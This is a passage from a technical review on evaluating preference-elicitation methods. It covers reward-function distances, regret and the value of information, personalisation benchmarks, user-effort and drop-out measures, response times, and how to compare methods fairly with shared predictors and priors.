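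*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) corrects two faults in EPIC, one of which is that EPIC can treat reward functions as different even when they always lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 2 in the first state and 0 in the second has the same average as a reward of 1 in both, so the robot should act the same way, but the EPIC distance may not be zero. STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances replace each reward with its average over the states that can follow, which removes this difference too.

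EPIC's other fault is that its guarantee on regret can be weak. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, provided the collection of steps covers what the best policies do. But the limit grows with the size of the rewards, which may be huge even when every policy earns nearly the same total, because large shaping terms cancel out. A method could satisfy the limit and still lose most of what a good policy could gain. Skalse and colleagues measure regret as a share of the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies. They prove that, on this measure, a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

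In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. Computing the STARC distance requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, or at least having a way to sample those responses. EPIC doesn't require this, which is useful if nobody knows yet where the system will operate. But EPIC also scores steps that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate on such steps, because nothing like them occurred in its training.

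STARC distances can be hard to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0. The estimates still put the five functions they tried in the expected order, so they were accurate enough to rank methods but not to measure how good any of them was.

None of this is needed when Pat makes one choice from a list, because there are no steps to shape and the ordinary Pearson distance already ignores differences in scale and added constants.

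### Regret and the value of a question

Regret is the most direct measure for a system that has to choose something. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) calculates it as the true utility of a person's best option minus that of the option the system recommends. The system recommends the option with the highest expected utility, meaning its average utility across all the preferences the system still thinks the person might have.

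*Expected value of information* (EVOI) applies the same idea to a single question. It is the expected utility of the best recommendation after the user answers, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best recommendation before the question is asked.

For example, suppose a service knows that a science article is worth 6 to Pat. A tennis article is worth either 8 or 2, and a finance article is worth either 5 or 0, with equal probability in each case. With no questions, the service recommends science. If it asks about tennis, half the time it learns that the tennis article is worth 8 and recommends that instead. Otherwise it stays with science. The average utility is 7, so the EVOI is 1. If it asks about finance, it will recommend science whatever Pat says, so the EVOI is 0, although both questions settle a 50–50 uncertainty. The service can also use EVOI to decide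 when to stop, since a question isn't worth asking if its EVOI is less than the utility lost by asking it.

Expected value of information (EVOI) is a good way to choose questions but a poor way to compare methods. Each method calculates it from its own probability distribution over the user's utilities, which could be wrong. Vendrov and colleagues also point out that the values generally aren't comparable across methods after the first question, because the methods have by then asked different questions and arrived at different distributions.

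Always asking the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI) doesn't guarantee the lowest regret. Vendrov and colleagues simulated users choosing between pairs of films from a catalogue of 1,682. An exhaustive search for the highest-EVOI question reduced regret the most over the first two questions. But it took six questions to reduce regret from just under 0.3 to 0.03, while a much simpler rule took five. The simpler rule randomly samples two possible sets of preferences from the system's current beliefs about the user, then asks the user to choose between the best film under each. The exhaustive search probably did worse later because it considers only one question ahead. Stopping the comparison after two questions would have favoured the exhaustive search, so it helps to report regret after every question.

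Regret has the same scale problem as utility, so an average over several people gives the most weight to those whose utilities happen to have the largest numbers. Dividing each person's regret by the difference in utility between their best and worst options helps correct this. In the five-article example, the first method's regret becomes 6/9, or 0.67.

A harder problem is that calculating regret requires the person's true utilities, and all the users in these experiments were simulated. With real people, a researcher could use a short menu, let each person study every option and rate them all afterwards, and calculate how much worse the system's pick was than the person's favourite, but nobody could do this with 1,682 films.

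### Scoring a personalised answer

An AI assistant usually writes an answer rather than choosing from a fixed set of options, and people may want the same facts presented in different ways. *PrefDisco* (2025) is a benchmark for this case that takes problems from existing tests, such as medical and mathematical questions, and adds simulated users with hidden preferences about the answer. One user might want formal definitions and thorough coverage, while another wants a casual tone and everyday examples. The assistant has no history with the user, so it has to find out by asking, and each user cares about only a few of the many things it could ask about.

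The benchmark's score, PrefAlign, measures how well the final answer suits the user, so the same answer can score differently for different users. A language model judges the answer against a rubric made from each user's preferences, and its judgements are combined into a weighted score.

The PrefDisco study tested 21 leading models of the time. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* reports that 29% of the attempts to elicit preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer. Newer models may do better.

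*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* also introduces a method called CAPE (cold-start adaptive preference elicitation). CAPE learns which preferences tend to go together from the complete preference profiles of many earlier users. When a new user answers a question, it updates its estimate of all their preferences, including ones it hasn't asked about. For instance, if someone rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises its estimate of the probability that they want formal definitions, and may ask about that next. After five questions, it predicts the full profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

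The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems from PrefDisco. They kept 15 possible preferences per problem, of which a typical user cared about two to four. They mainly compared it with an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to ask questions through reinforcement learning, with a PrefAlign score after each conversation as the reward. They also included a baseline that asked no questions and gave everyone an answer written for the average profile.

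The results use a rescaled version of PrefAlign, in which an answer written with no information about the user's preferences scores 0 and one written with the user's full profile scores 100.

| | No questions, average profile | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematical | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common-sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
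| Mean | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

The paper's main result is 80.8% alignment for CAPE and 68.5% for reinforcement learning. These percentages measure how far a response falls between the generic answer and the fully informed one, not the share of preferences satisfied. The average profile scored 75.5% without any questions and beat reinforcement learning in three of the four subjects. So most of CAPE's score comes from information about people in general, and its five questions added about 5 points.

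Choosing the questions adaptively added even less. In a separate comparison, CAPE's adaptive questions closed 24% of the remaining gap, while random questions with the same statistical model closed 21%. The large gain over reinforcement learning is good evidence that learning which preferences tend to occur together works better than learning to ask from a single reward at the end, but it is weak evidence for CAPE's question policy.

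The simulated users gave short, consistent answers, and real people might not. PrefAlign also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A medical answer could match a user's preferred tone and level of detail but recommend the wrong treatment.

### What satisfaction ratings miss

Satisfaction ratings from real people don't require a known utility function, and they cover things that a rubric might leave out. But the ratings can depend on the assistant's questions as well as its answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied this in an experiment with 180 people. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away.

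Each participant made three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. The researchers had prepared the three recommendations in advance, so that every participant received one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves, recommend one they could install, and mention that delivery would take two weeks.

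| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood them (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The effect on reading time was moderate, at 0.54 standard deviations. The paper gives no effect size for satisfaction, but its means and standard deviations imply one of about 0.3. Participants who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check the recommendations, but their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

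A benchmark that used only satisfaction would score asking questions higher, which would be partly right. When the assistant asked questions, its recommendations followed people's stated preferences, and people requested fewer changes for reasons of taste. Without questions, it had to pick at random. But both groups received the same number of faulty recommendations, and the ratings didn't show that the more satisfied group was accepting more of them.

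The questions don't seem to have made people much worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for sound recommendations and by 13 for faulty ones, so the gap hardly changed. Accepting more recommendations might save time and do little harm when the assistant rarely makes mistakes, but two-thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty.

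More worryingly for elicitation, 60% of people who had answered questions accepted a recommendation whose fault lay in a part of the decision they had discussed with the assistant, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. They also pointed out the fault less often when it lay in a part they had discussed (23% of cases, compared with 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once the assistant has asked about it. People may also read less carefully when a recommendation visibly follows what they said. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions and the personalised recommendations always came together. Participants also didn't have to live with their decisions, and might have checked more carefully if they had.

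### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on how the result will be used. If the system picks one option from a known set, regret is the right score, because mistakes about options it would never choose don't affect its decision. If the set will change, or the system will act in untested situations, evaluators need to check the utilities themselves. Pearson distance is enough for single choices, while EPIC or STARC suits systems that act over many steps.

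Parameter error matters most when the estimated weights are themselves the result someone needs. A transport planner who wants to know what travellers would pay to save an hour needs an accurate figure, not just a correct ranking of routes. For written answers, a rubric score such as PrefAlign is useful if the benchmark also reports a baseline that asks no questions and checks separately that the answers are correct.

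Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of whether people enjoy using a system and would use it again. To judge whether the system understood them, researchers also need a test like Zheng and colleagues', in which they plant faults and measure how often people accept them.

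## How should the human time and mental effort of each method be counted?

A news service could probably predict a reader's choices very well after questioning them for an hour, but few readers would put up with that. To compare the time and effort of different methods fairly, researchers have counted questions, words typed and seconds spent, asked people how much effort they felt they had made, and recorded how many gave up. The methods often rank differently depending on which measure is used.

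### Questions, words and seconds

The number of questions is the easiest thing to count, but it can mislead badly because questions take different amounts of time. Suppose an open question takes Pat 60 seconds to answer and adds 4 percentage points to the predictor's accuracy, while a comparison of two articles takes 8 seconds and adds 1 point. The open question adds four times as much accuracy per question, but comparisons add 7.5 points per minute, compared with 4 for the open question.

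Counting the words a user types misses the effort of answering by clicking. A user who ranks ten articles types nothing, but has to read all ten and decide on their order. The count also omits sentences the user deletes and any thinking before a short reply.

Response time in seconds combines reading, thinking and answering. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. The workers dragged New York hotels into order of preference, based on each hotel's guest rating, price, and travel time to Times Square and the nearest airport. One group of 202 ranked every hotel in sets of two to ten. The other 206 saw ten hotels at a time and ranked their top choices, from just the first to all ten.

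Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's times. A full ranking took about 5.33 seconds per hotel. Ranking the top k of ten took about 32.25 + 1.38k seconds, so naming one favourite took about 34 seconds and each further place added about 1.4. The researchers think most of the time went on reading the descriptions and forming a preference, which people must do however many places they fill in. The lines are only approximate, since they predict different times for ordering all ten hotels: 53 seconds from the full-ranking line and 46 from the top-k line.

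We can combine these times with a rough measure of how much each answer reveals. If N possible answers are equally likely beforehand, an answer carries log₂(N) bits of information. There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten hotels, so a full ranking of them carries 21.8 bits.

| Question | Seconds | Bits | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two hotels | 10.7 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Choose the best of ten | 33.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
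| Rank all ten | 53.3 | 21.8 | 24.5 |

Ranking all ten hotels is far better value than the other two, which are about equal. Zhao and colleagues' system does a more careful version of this calculation. For every question it could ask, it divides the expected gain in information about people's utilities by the cost of the answer, then asks the question with the highest result. They tried several measures of information in a simulation with a budget of 90 cents. The system almost always asked for full rankings under one measure, and did not often ask for the best of ten under any of them. With the measure Zhao and colleagues designed, reaching a given accuracy cost 20% to 24% less than with randomly chosen questions.

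That simulation used effort measurements from real people, but its program-generated answers did not account for fatigue. A person who gets tired of dragging hotels into order may fill in the last few places carelessly, and the ranking would then provide less information about their preferences than the table indicates.

The prices in cents are based on the workers' earnings of about $3.16 an hour. A higher wage would raise the price of every question in the same proportion, so a budget would cover fewer questions, but the same question would still give the most information per dollar.

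Measuring effort in seconds has weaknesses too. The clock keeps running if Pat gets up to answer the door, which is a good reason to report medians. And half a minute spent on a painful trade-off may take more mental effort than a minute of looking at holiday photos.

### When the clock should run

A system that uses a language model may need several seconds to produce its next question. Li and colleagues subtracted this delay when they plotted accuracy against time in the GATE experiments. That makes sense if the aim is to compare the questions, because the delay depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider's servers are, and a faster model could remove it. But the delay is still part of the time Pat spends using the system.

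The decision can change which method wins. In the example above, suppose the system takes w seconds to produce either kind of question. Comparisons then add 60/(8 + w) points per minute, and open questions add 240/(60 + w). With a wait of 5 seconds, comparisons still lead by 4.6 to 3.7. The two are equal at about 9 seconds, and beyond that open questions are the better use of Pat's time because she waits less often.

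Subtracting the time spent waiting for the system doesn't fully remove the delay's effect. GATE participants had five minutes in total, including waiting, so slow replies left time for fewer questions. The corrected curves sometimes ended before the five-minute mark, and Li and colleagues extended them by assuming that accuracy stayed constant. A faster system might have improved its accuracy in that time. Reporting results both with and without waiting time is safest.

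The choice of when to stop timing also matters. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reading the recommendation. Questions can therefore offset some of the time they take, and timing that stops at the last answer would leave this out, though some of the saving may have come from people checking the recommendation less.

### Perceived effort and the NASA Task Load Index

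Researchers often ask people how hard they found a task, and many borrow their wording from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. In the full index, people rate six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, effort and frustration. They then compare all 15 pairs of items and say which of the two contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick an item becomes its weight, so if someone picks frustration in all five of its pairs, it gets 5/15, or a third, of the total weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the ratings.

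Li and colleagues measured effort with a single rating of mental demand, from 1 to 7. Participants generally found GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph about their preferences, and often less so. Labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions seemed especially easy.

This is weak evidence, partly because the question's wording differed between groups. People who wrote a paragraph rated how demanding it was to write their answer, while everyone else rated how demanding it was to interact with the chatbot. Someone could find a chatbot easy to use and still find some of its questions hard. Each person also tried only one method, so they couldn't compare it with the others. A single item about mental demand can also miss other burdens, such as the frustration of waiting or the physical work of typing on a phone.

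In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012), 32 participants, mostly students and researchers in information technology, each tried eight ways of expressing preferences about holidays, so they could compare them. After each one, they rated on 7-point scales how much effort it took and how much they liked it.

Putting 27 complete holidays in order took the most effort and was the least popular task. Simple tasks, such as rating a location or a type of accommodation on a scale, took little effort, and people liked them fairly well. But for rating whole holidays, participants liked the AffectButton, a drawn face whose expression changes as the user moves the mouse, at least as much as an ordinary rating scale, even though they found it harder to use. The AffectButton scored 3.9 for effort and 4.2 for liking, while the rating scale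 scored 2.8 and 3.9.

In another task, participants started from a random holiday and changed one property at a time until they reached their favourite, then did the same to find their least favourite. They rated this as more effort (3.0 against 2.0) and less intuitive than putting the properties in order, but they still liked it. The task also showed that, for 34% of participants, the best and worst holidays had at least one property in common, such as a hotel, which the simpler tasks could not show. These participants may not have cared about that property, or its appeal may have depended on the rest of the holiday, a dependence that a method scoring each property separately can't represent.

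Pommeranz and colleagues concluded that people may accept extra effort when it lets them express more, but acknowledge that the methods may just have been more entertaining. The extra effort didn't always lead to better results. Participants thought that lists of holidays based on facial expressions matched their preferences less well than lists based on ordinary ratings, which the researchers attribute to the crude way they turned expressions into a ranking. A benchmark needs separate scores for effort, liking and accuracy, since a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the others.

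### Fatigue and drop-out

Effort can also build up over a session. In a second experiment, Pommeranz and colleagues asked 41 people to rate 30 songs and 30 pictures of celebrities, which took about half an hour. Participants had to give each item a thumbs up, thumbs down or neutral rating. They could then add a star rating, an AffectButton face and their own words, in that order. On average, they completed 1.9 of these levels per item in the first half and 1.8 in the second.

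That decline is small, and people's opinion of the item made a bigger difference. They completed 2.1 levels for items they liked, 1.85 for items they disliked and 1.6 for those they felt neutral about. It may be better to ask Pat for details about things she already has an opinion on than to shorten every question equally. But the experiment measured only how much people were willing to say. Tired people may also answer less carefully, which researchers could check by repeating some early questions at the end.

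The clearest sign that a method takes too much time or effort is that people abandon it. *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation to Reduce the Cold Start Problem* (Fink, 2025) compared four picture-based methods for an app that recommends leisure activities. The methods were swiping to like or dislike an activity, giving it one to five stars, choosing between two activities, and picking the best and worst of four. A total of 382 participants completed the study.

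Swiping had the highest completion rate and the best usability scores, but participants judged its profiles the least accurate. They judged the profiles from star ratings the most accurate, though star ratings took longer and fewer people finished. Choosing between two activities had the lowest completion rate, while picking from four had a good completion rate despite taking significantly longer than any other method. Based on time alone, we would have expected more people to finish when choosing between two than when picking from four. However, each participant used two methods, so some who quit during the second may have been tired from the first.

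Drop-out also distorts accuracy scores, because researchers can usually measure accuracy only for people who finish. Suppose 90% of new users finish a quick method, which then predicts their choices with 75% accuracy. A longer method reaches 80% accuracy, but only 60% of new users finish it. Suppose also that a baseline that asks no questions is 65% accurate, and that this score is used for everyone who quits. Across all new users, the quick method then averages 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 65 = 74%, and the longer one averages 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 65 = 74%, so the longer method's 5-point lead disappears. The comparison would be more accurate still if it used the answers people gave before they quit, provided the predictor can work with a partial set.

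### Accuracy–time curves

The rates in the first example, 7.5 and 4 points per minute, can't continue for long. Each answer usually adds less than the one before, and some kinds of question run out of useful things to ask sooner than others. An accuracy–time curve, like those from the GATE experiments, shows this. Suppose the two kinds of question led to these gains over the no-questions baseline:

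| Minutes of questioning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (points gained) | 7.5 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Open questions (points gained) | 4 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Comparisons are better for anyone who stops before three minutes, and open questions for anyone who continues longer. If we join the points with straight lines, starting from zero, the area under the curve is 45 for comparisons and 43 for open questions, or average gains of 9.0 and 8.6 points over the five minutes.

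These averages are the gains we should expect if a person is equally likely to stop at any moment in the five minutes. The area is therefore a reasonable score for a service whose users leave unpredictably, but a poor one for a service that always asks questions for two minutes. The area also depends on where the curve ends. If questioning continued for a sixth minute with no further gains, the areas would be 56 and 57, and open questions would score higher. When researchers know how long people stay, they can weight each moment by the share of people who stop then.

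### Which methods are worth considering?

One method *dominates* another if it is at least as accurate, takes no more human time and effort, and is strictly better on at least one of these measures. Dominated methods can be ruled out, and those that remain form the *Pareto front*. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much extra time and effort a gain in accuracy is worth.

*Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* (Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi, 2020) compared four short questionnaires for recommending articles and images. One asked people to tick topics that interested them, another asked them to rate twelve sample items, and a third was a ten-item personality test. The researchers created the fourth, TellY, by interviewing 23 people about why they liked certain articles and images. They turned the most common reasons into four checklists about qualities people like, activities they enjoy,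 things that inspire them and their current goals.

The researchers recruited 518 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each one a questionnaire. Participants rated the questionnaire's mental demand, effort and frustration on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score. Participants then bookmarked at least three of twelve articles and three of twelve images. The researchers trained a predictor on some participants' answers and bookmarks and tested it on the other participants. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted bookmarks that are correct with the share of actual bookmarks that the predictor finds.

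| Questionnaire | F1 | Rated effort | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality test | 0.26 | 2.30 | 29 |
| Topics | 0.30 | 2.27 | 16 |
| Sample items | 0.30 | 2.53 | 55 |
| TellY | 0.34 | 2.26 | 38 |

By rated effort, TellY dominates all the other methods, though its tiny lead over the topic list is not statistically significant. By median time, the topic list is not dominated either, because it took 22 seconds less than TellY, which is less than half as long. The effort ratings barely reflected this difference. All four average ratings were near the bottom of the scale, so the scale may not be sensitive enough to distinguish tasks that take less than a minute.

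TellY scores 0.04 higher in F1 than the topic list but takes 22 seconds longer, a gain of about 0.0018 per extra second. TellY is the better choice only if a second of the user's time is worth less F1 than that. A baseline that asked no questions and always predicted the most popular articles and images scored 0.08. The topic list scored 0.22 higher and took 16 seconds, a gain of about 0.014 per second, so asking nothing is better only if a second is worth more than that. However, this baseline always picked the same six items, while people bookmarked eight or nine on average. A better baseline would make the questions look less worthwhile.

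When Schnabel and colleagues removed any one of TellY's four checklists, F1 fell to 0.28 or 0.29, slightly below the topic list's score. We therefore can't assume that its advantage grows in proportion to the time users spend on it. On an accuracy–time curve, TellY might look worse than the topic list until its last few seconds.

### Response times as evidence of preference strength

So far, response time has counted only against a method, but it may also indicate how strongly a person prefers one option. If Pat instantly picks a tennis article over a finance article, she probably has a strong preference. If she hesitates, she may like them about equally. Recording her response times could make a method more accurate without taking any more of her time.

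Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model called drift diffusion to explain the link. In this model, a person deciding between A and B gathers evidence until it clearly favours one of them. The balance of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed r, the difference in utility, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses A when the balance reaches a, or B when it reaches −a. A larger a means a more cautious person. The model gives two formulas:

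P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r

The first is the logistic choice rule with b = 2a. In the second, tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as ar grows, and the average time is a² when r = 0. With a = 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

| Difference in utility | Probability of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
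| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the difference grows from 2 to 4, the person almost always picks the better option in both cases, but decides in about half the time. Response times are therefore most useful where choices give the least information about the strength of a preference. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when utilities are weighted sums of features, a choice-only method's error can grow exponentially as preferences get stronger, while their method's error grows much more slowly. Their method also performed better on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

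Real response times also include the time a person needs to read the question, which may be nearly constant for pictures but varies with the length and difficulty of a text. People also differ in how fast they decide. To deal with this, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within the same person and uses only their order. In simulations, the method matched a standard model that ignored response times while using 61% to 83% as much data.

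When Kaufmann and colleagues tried the approach on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from language models, the times were not a useful sign of preference strength. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was much more useful, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. The researchers suspect that other parts of the task inflated the response times, since workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the answers on several criteria and explain their choices. A test of response times should therefore record the moment of each choice before asking for anything else.

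The drift-diffusion model also suggests a reason to distrust comparisons based on the number of questions. A policy that selects pairs on which its prediction is close to 50–50 will often select two options the person likes about equally, and these choices are the slowest in the model. Such a policy may need fewer questions than a random one but save less time than the count implies.

### Who bears the cost?

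Average times can hide large differences between people. Suppose the 60 seconds for an open question consist of 20 seconds of reading and thinking and 40 seconds of typing. Someone who types a third as fast needs 140 seconds. In five minutes, they can answer two open questions instead of the average person's five, and they gain 1.7 points of accuracy per minute instead of 4. Comparisons would still give them 7.5 points per minute if they read at the usual speed. For someone answering in a second language, long descriptions might slow down the comparisons too.

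With a fixed time limit, this difference in time becomes a difference in accuracy. The method would appear to predict slow typists' preferences badly, but only because they had answered fewer questions. Running the same test with a fixed number of questions and no time limit would separate speed from accuracy. Reporting the time taken by the slowest tenth of participants and the drop-out rate for each group would also help.

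The existing studies provide little evidence on any of this, because their participants were probably quicker than average with a computer. Schnabel et al. and Zhao et al. recruited people who do online tasks for money. Li et al. suggest that methods which require less typing could help people with little time or limited physical ability, but they didn't test the idea on those people. All of their participants spoke English and lived in the United States.

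Sometimes one group of people answers the questions and another benefits. Zhao and colleagues' motivating example is a company where a few managers must choose among many job candidates. To save the managers' time, the system puts most of its questions to other employees and uses their answers to predict what the managers would prefer. If a benchmark counts only the managers' time, the method will seem to take almost no human time.

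## What must be kept equal for a comparison to be fair?

One elicitation method can score higher than another without asking better questions. Its predictor may make better use of the answers, start with a better prior, or have more data from other people. The method may also have been given more of the participants' time or been tuned for longer. To find out what the questions contributed, researchers have to hold these factors equal or measure their effects separately.

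### Crossing question policies with predictors

Suppose one team publishes a method that is 74% accurate, and another team publishes one that is 80% accurate. Each method has its own question policy and its own predictor. A grid can show where the 6 points come from. Researchers question people with each policy, then give every set of answers to both predictors. They also include a policy that picks questions at random. The results might look like this:

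| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 70% | 76% |
| Policy 1 | 74% | 77% |
| Policy 2 | 71% | 80% |

Predictor 2 scores 6 points higher on average, while Policies 1 and 2 both average 75.5%, so the second method leads because of its predictor. But each predictor does best with the policy from its own method, so a company that already uses Predictor 1 should choose Policy 1, even though it comes from the method with the lower score.

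The grid needs only one group of people per policy, because researchers can run any number of predictors on the same recorded answers. Three policies and two predictors, for example, need three groups rather than six. If a policy relies on its own predictor to choose questions, researchers can keep that predictor during questioning and apply the other one to the recorded answers afterwards.

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) used such a grid in market research, crossing four ways of choosing questions with two ways of estimating utilities. Its own "polyhedral" policy keeps track of all the utilities that fit a person's answers so far and looks for a question that cuts this set roughly in half, across its longest direction. The alternatives were random questions, a standard fixed design, and a design customised with data from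 earlier respondents or a manager's judgement. The simulated respondents differed a lot or a little and answered more or less accurately, which made 32 combinations. The polyhedral policy did well in many of them, particularly when respondents differed a lot and answered accurately, a pattern that a test with one estimator and one kind of respondent could not have shown.

Another row in the grid could test whether adapting the questions to the person matters. Pat would answer the questions that the method had asked somebody else. If the predictions were just as good, the benefit would come from the questions themselves rather than from adapting them. Comparing adaptive with random questions is a looser version of this test. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, CAPE did as well with five adaptive questions as with six random ones.

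### Data that suit only one learner

A predictor often does best with its own policy, because the policy chooses questions to reduce that predictor's uncertainty. Suppose Pat likes long science articles but short sports articles, and a method models her utility for an article as a weighted sum, with one weight for science and one for length. Once the method has good estimates of both weights, its policy moves on to other subjects. A better predictor could learn that the length Pat prefers depends on the subject, but only from answers about long and short articles on both subjects. The policy may have asked very few such questions, while random selection would include some by chance.

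Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether the sentences one text classification model selects for labeling are also useful for training another. Three models each chose sentences for people to label from four collections of text. They then trained every model on every selection and compared the results with training on the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Training on a model's own selections beat training on random sentences in 60.9% of cases, while training on another model's selections did so in only 37.5%.

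In one test, models had to tell objective sentences from subjective ones. One neural network reached 87.6% accuracy when trained on sentences it had chosen itself, 86.7% with random sentences, and 85.8% with sentences chosen by a different network. Many of the differences were about this small. In a second task, finding names of people, places and organisations in text, selected data generally beat random data even when a different model had selected them. These models are old and weren't learning preferences, so the percentages may not apply to elicitation. But any policy that selects data using one model's uncertainty could also choose data that are less useful to another model.

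In the GATE experiments, GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, so the scores measure how well that pairing worked. A benchmark should also include at least one predictor that played no part in choosing the questions, because people's answers are sometimes kept for longer than the predictor. A news service, for example, might replace its language model every few months, but it can't ask all its readers to answer the questions again.

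### Agentic-Priors and the no-questions baseline

The Agentic-Priors study, from October 2026, shows how much of a score can come from the prior. Arcanjo and colleagues used the same Bayesian learner and the same choices for nearly all the methods they compared. Their language-model prior differs from the blank prior only in its starting guess about each preference. They also built a survey prior from the choices of everyone outside the test group, 284 to 1,204 people depending on the dataset.

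The test of each prior used 100 people per dataset, with three held-out choices in each of five orderings. The table gives accuracy before the learner had seen any of a person's choices. Its last two columns give the number of surveyed people needed to match the language model's prior, first by log-loss and then by accuracy.

| | Blank prior | Language model's prior | Survey prior | People (log-loss) | People (accuracy) |
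|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 | 6 |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 | under 6 |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 | under 2 |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 | 3 |
| Electric cars | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 | under 3 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 | 4 |

All seven gains over the blank prior, from 5 to 40 percentage points, were statistically significant. But the two largest partly reflect a poor baseline, because on the two travel datasets the blank prior did worse than random guessing, which would score 35% and 25%. Measured against guessing, the gains are 27.5 and 37 points instead of 37 and 40.

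A blank prior, which treats liking and disliking a feature as equally likely, can do worse than guessing. Suppose this gives an option with an extreme price a utility of either 3 or −3, while two ordinary options have a utility of 0. Under the logistic rule, the probability of choosing the extreme option is 0.91 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, an average of 0.47. That is higher than the average for either ordinary option, so the model predicts the extreme option, and it will usually be wrong if people avoid extremes.

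The London trips show why every benchmark should report both the no-questions baseline and the final score. Accuracy with the language model's prior rose from 62% to 81% after three choices, so the choices added only 19 points. Reporting only that improvement would also mislead. The learner with a blank prior started at 22% and caught up after one choice, so it would seem to have learned 40 points more from the same choice.

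A prior also affects how fast a method learns. It contains a best guess about each preference and a *covariance*, which describes how uncertain those guesses are and which preferences tend to go together. Arcanjo and colleagues swapped these parts between a language model's prior and a survey prior. Combining the language model's guesses with the survey's covariance changed accuracy by at most 2 points before any choices. After five choices between beers, the same swap raised accuracy from 73.6% to 78.4%, level with the survey prior. Without the swap, we might have blamed the language model's guesses for its prior's slower learning.

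The prior can also influence which questions a method asks. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* points out that earlier polyhedral policies implicitly treated all possible utilities as equally likely. In its simulations, modelling people's mistakes and adding better priors improved the choice of questions where it had been weak. Two policies therefore need the same prior when choosing questions as well as when making predictions.

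### What each method knows about people

In Arcanjo and colleagues' main test, the language model received a short description of each person, with details such as their age, income and reason for travelling. Without these details, accuracy on the London trips fell from 62% to 47%. Accuracy also fell significantly for Swiss travel and beer but rose slightly on the other four datasets, so most of the prior's value came from general knowledge about the task.

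A comparison can easily mislead if only one method has such facts. AutoElicit, an earlier method that also gets its prior from a language model, scored 23% on the London trips without them and 46% with them. The newer method leads by 24 percentage points when neither method has the facts and by 16 when both do, but it would lead by 39 if only the newer method had them.

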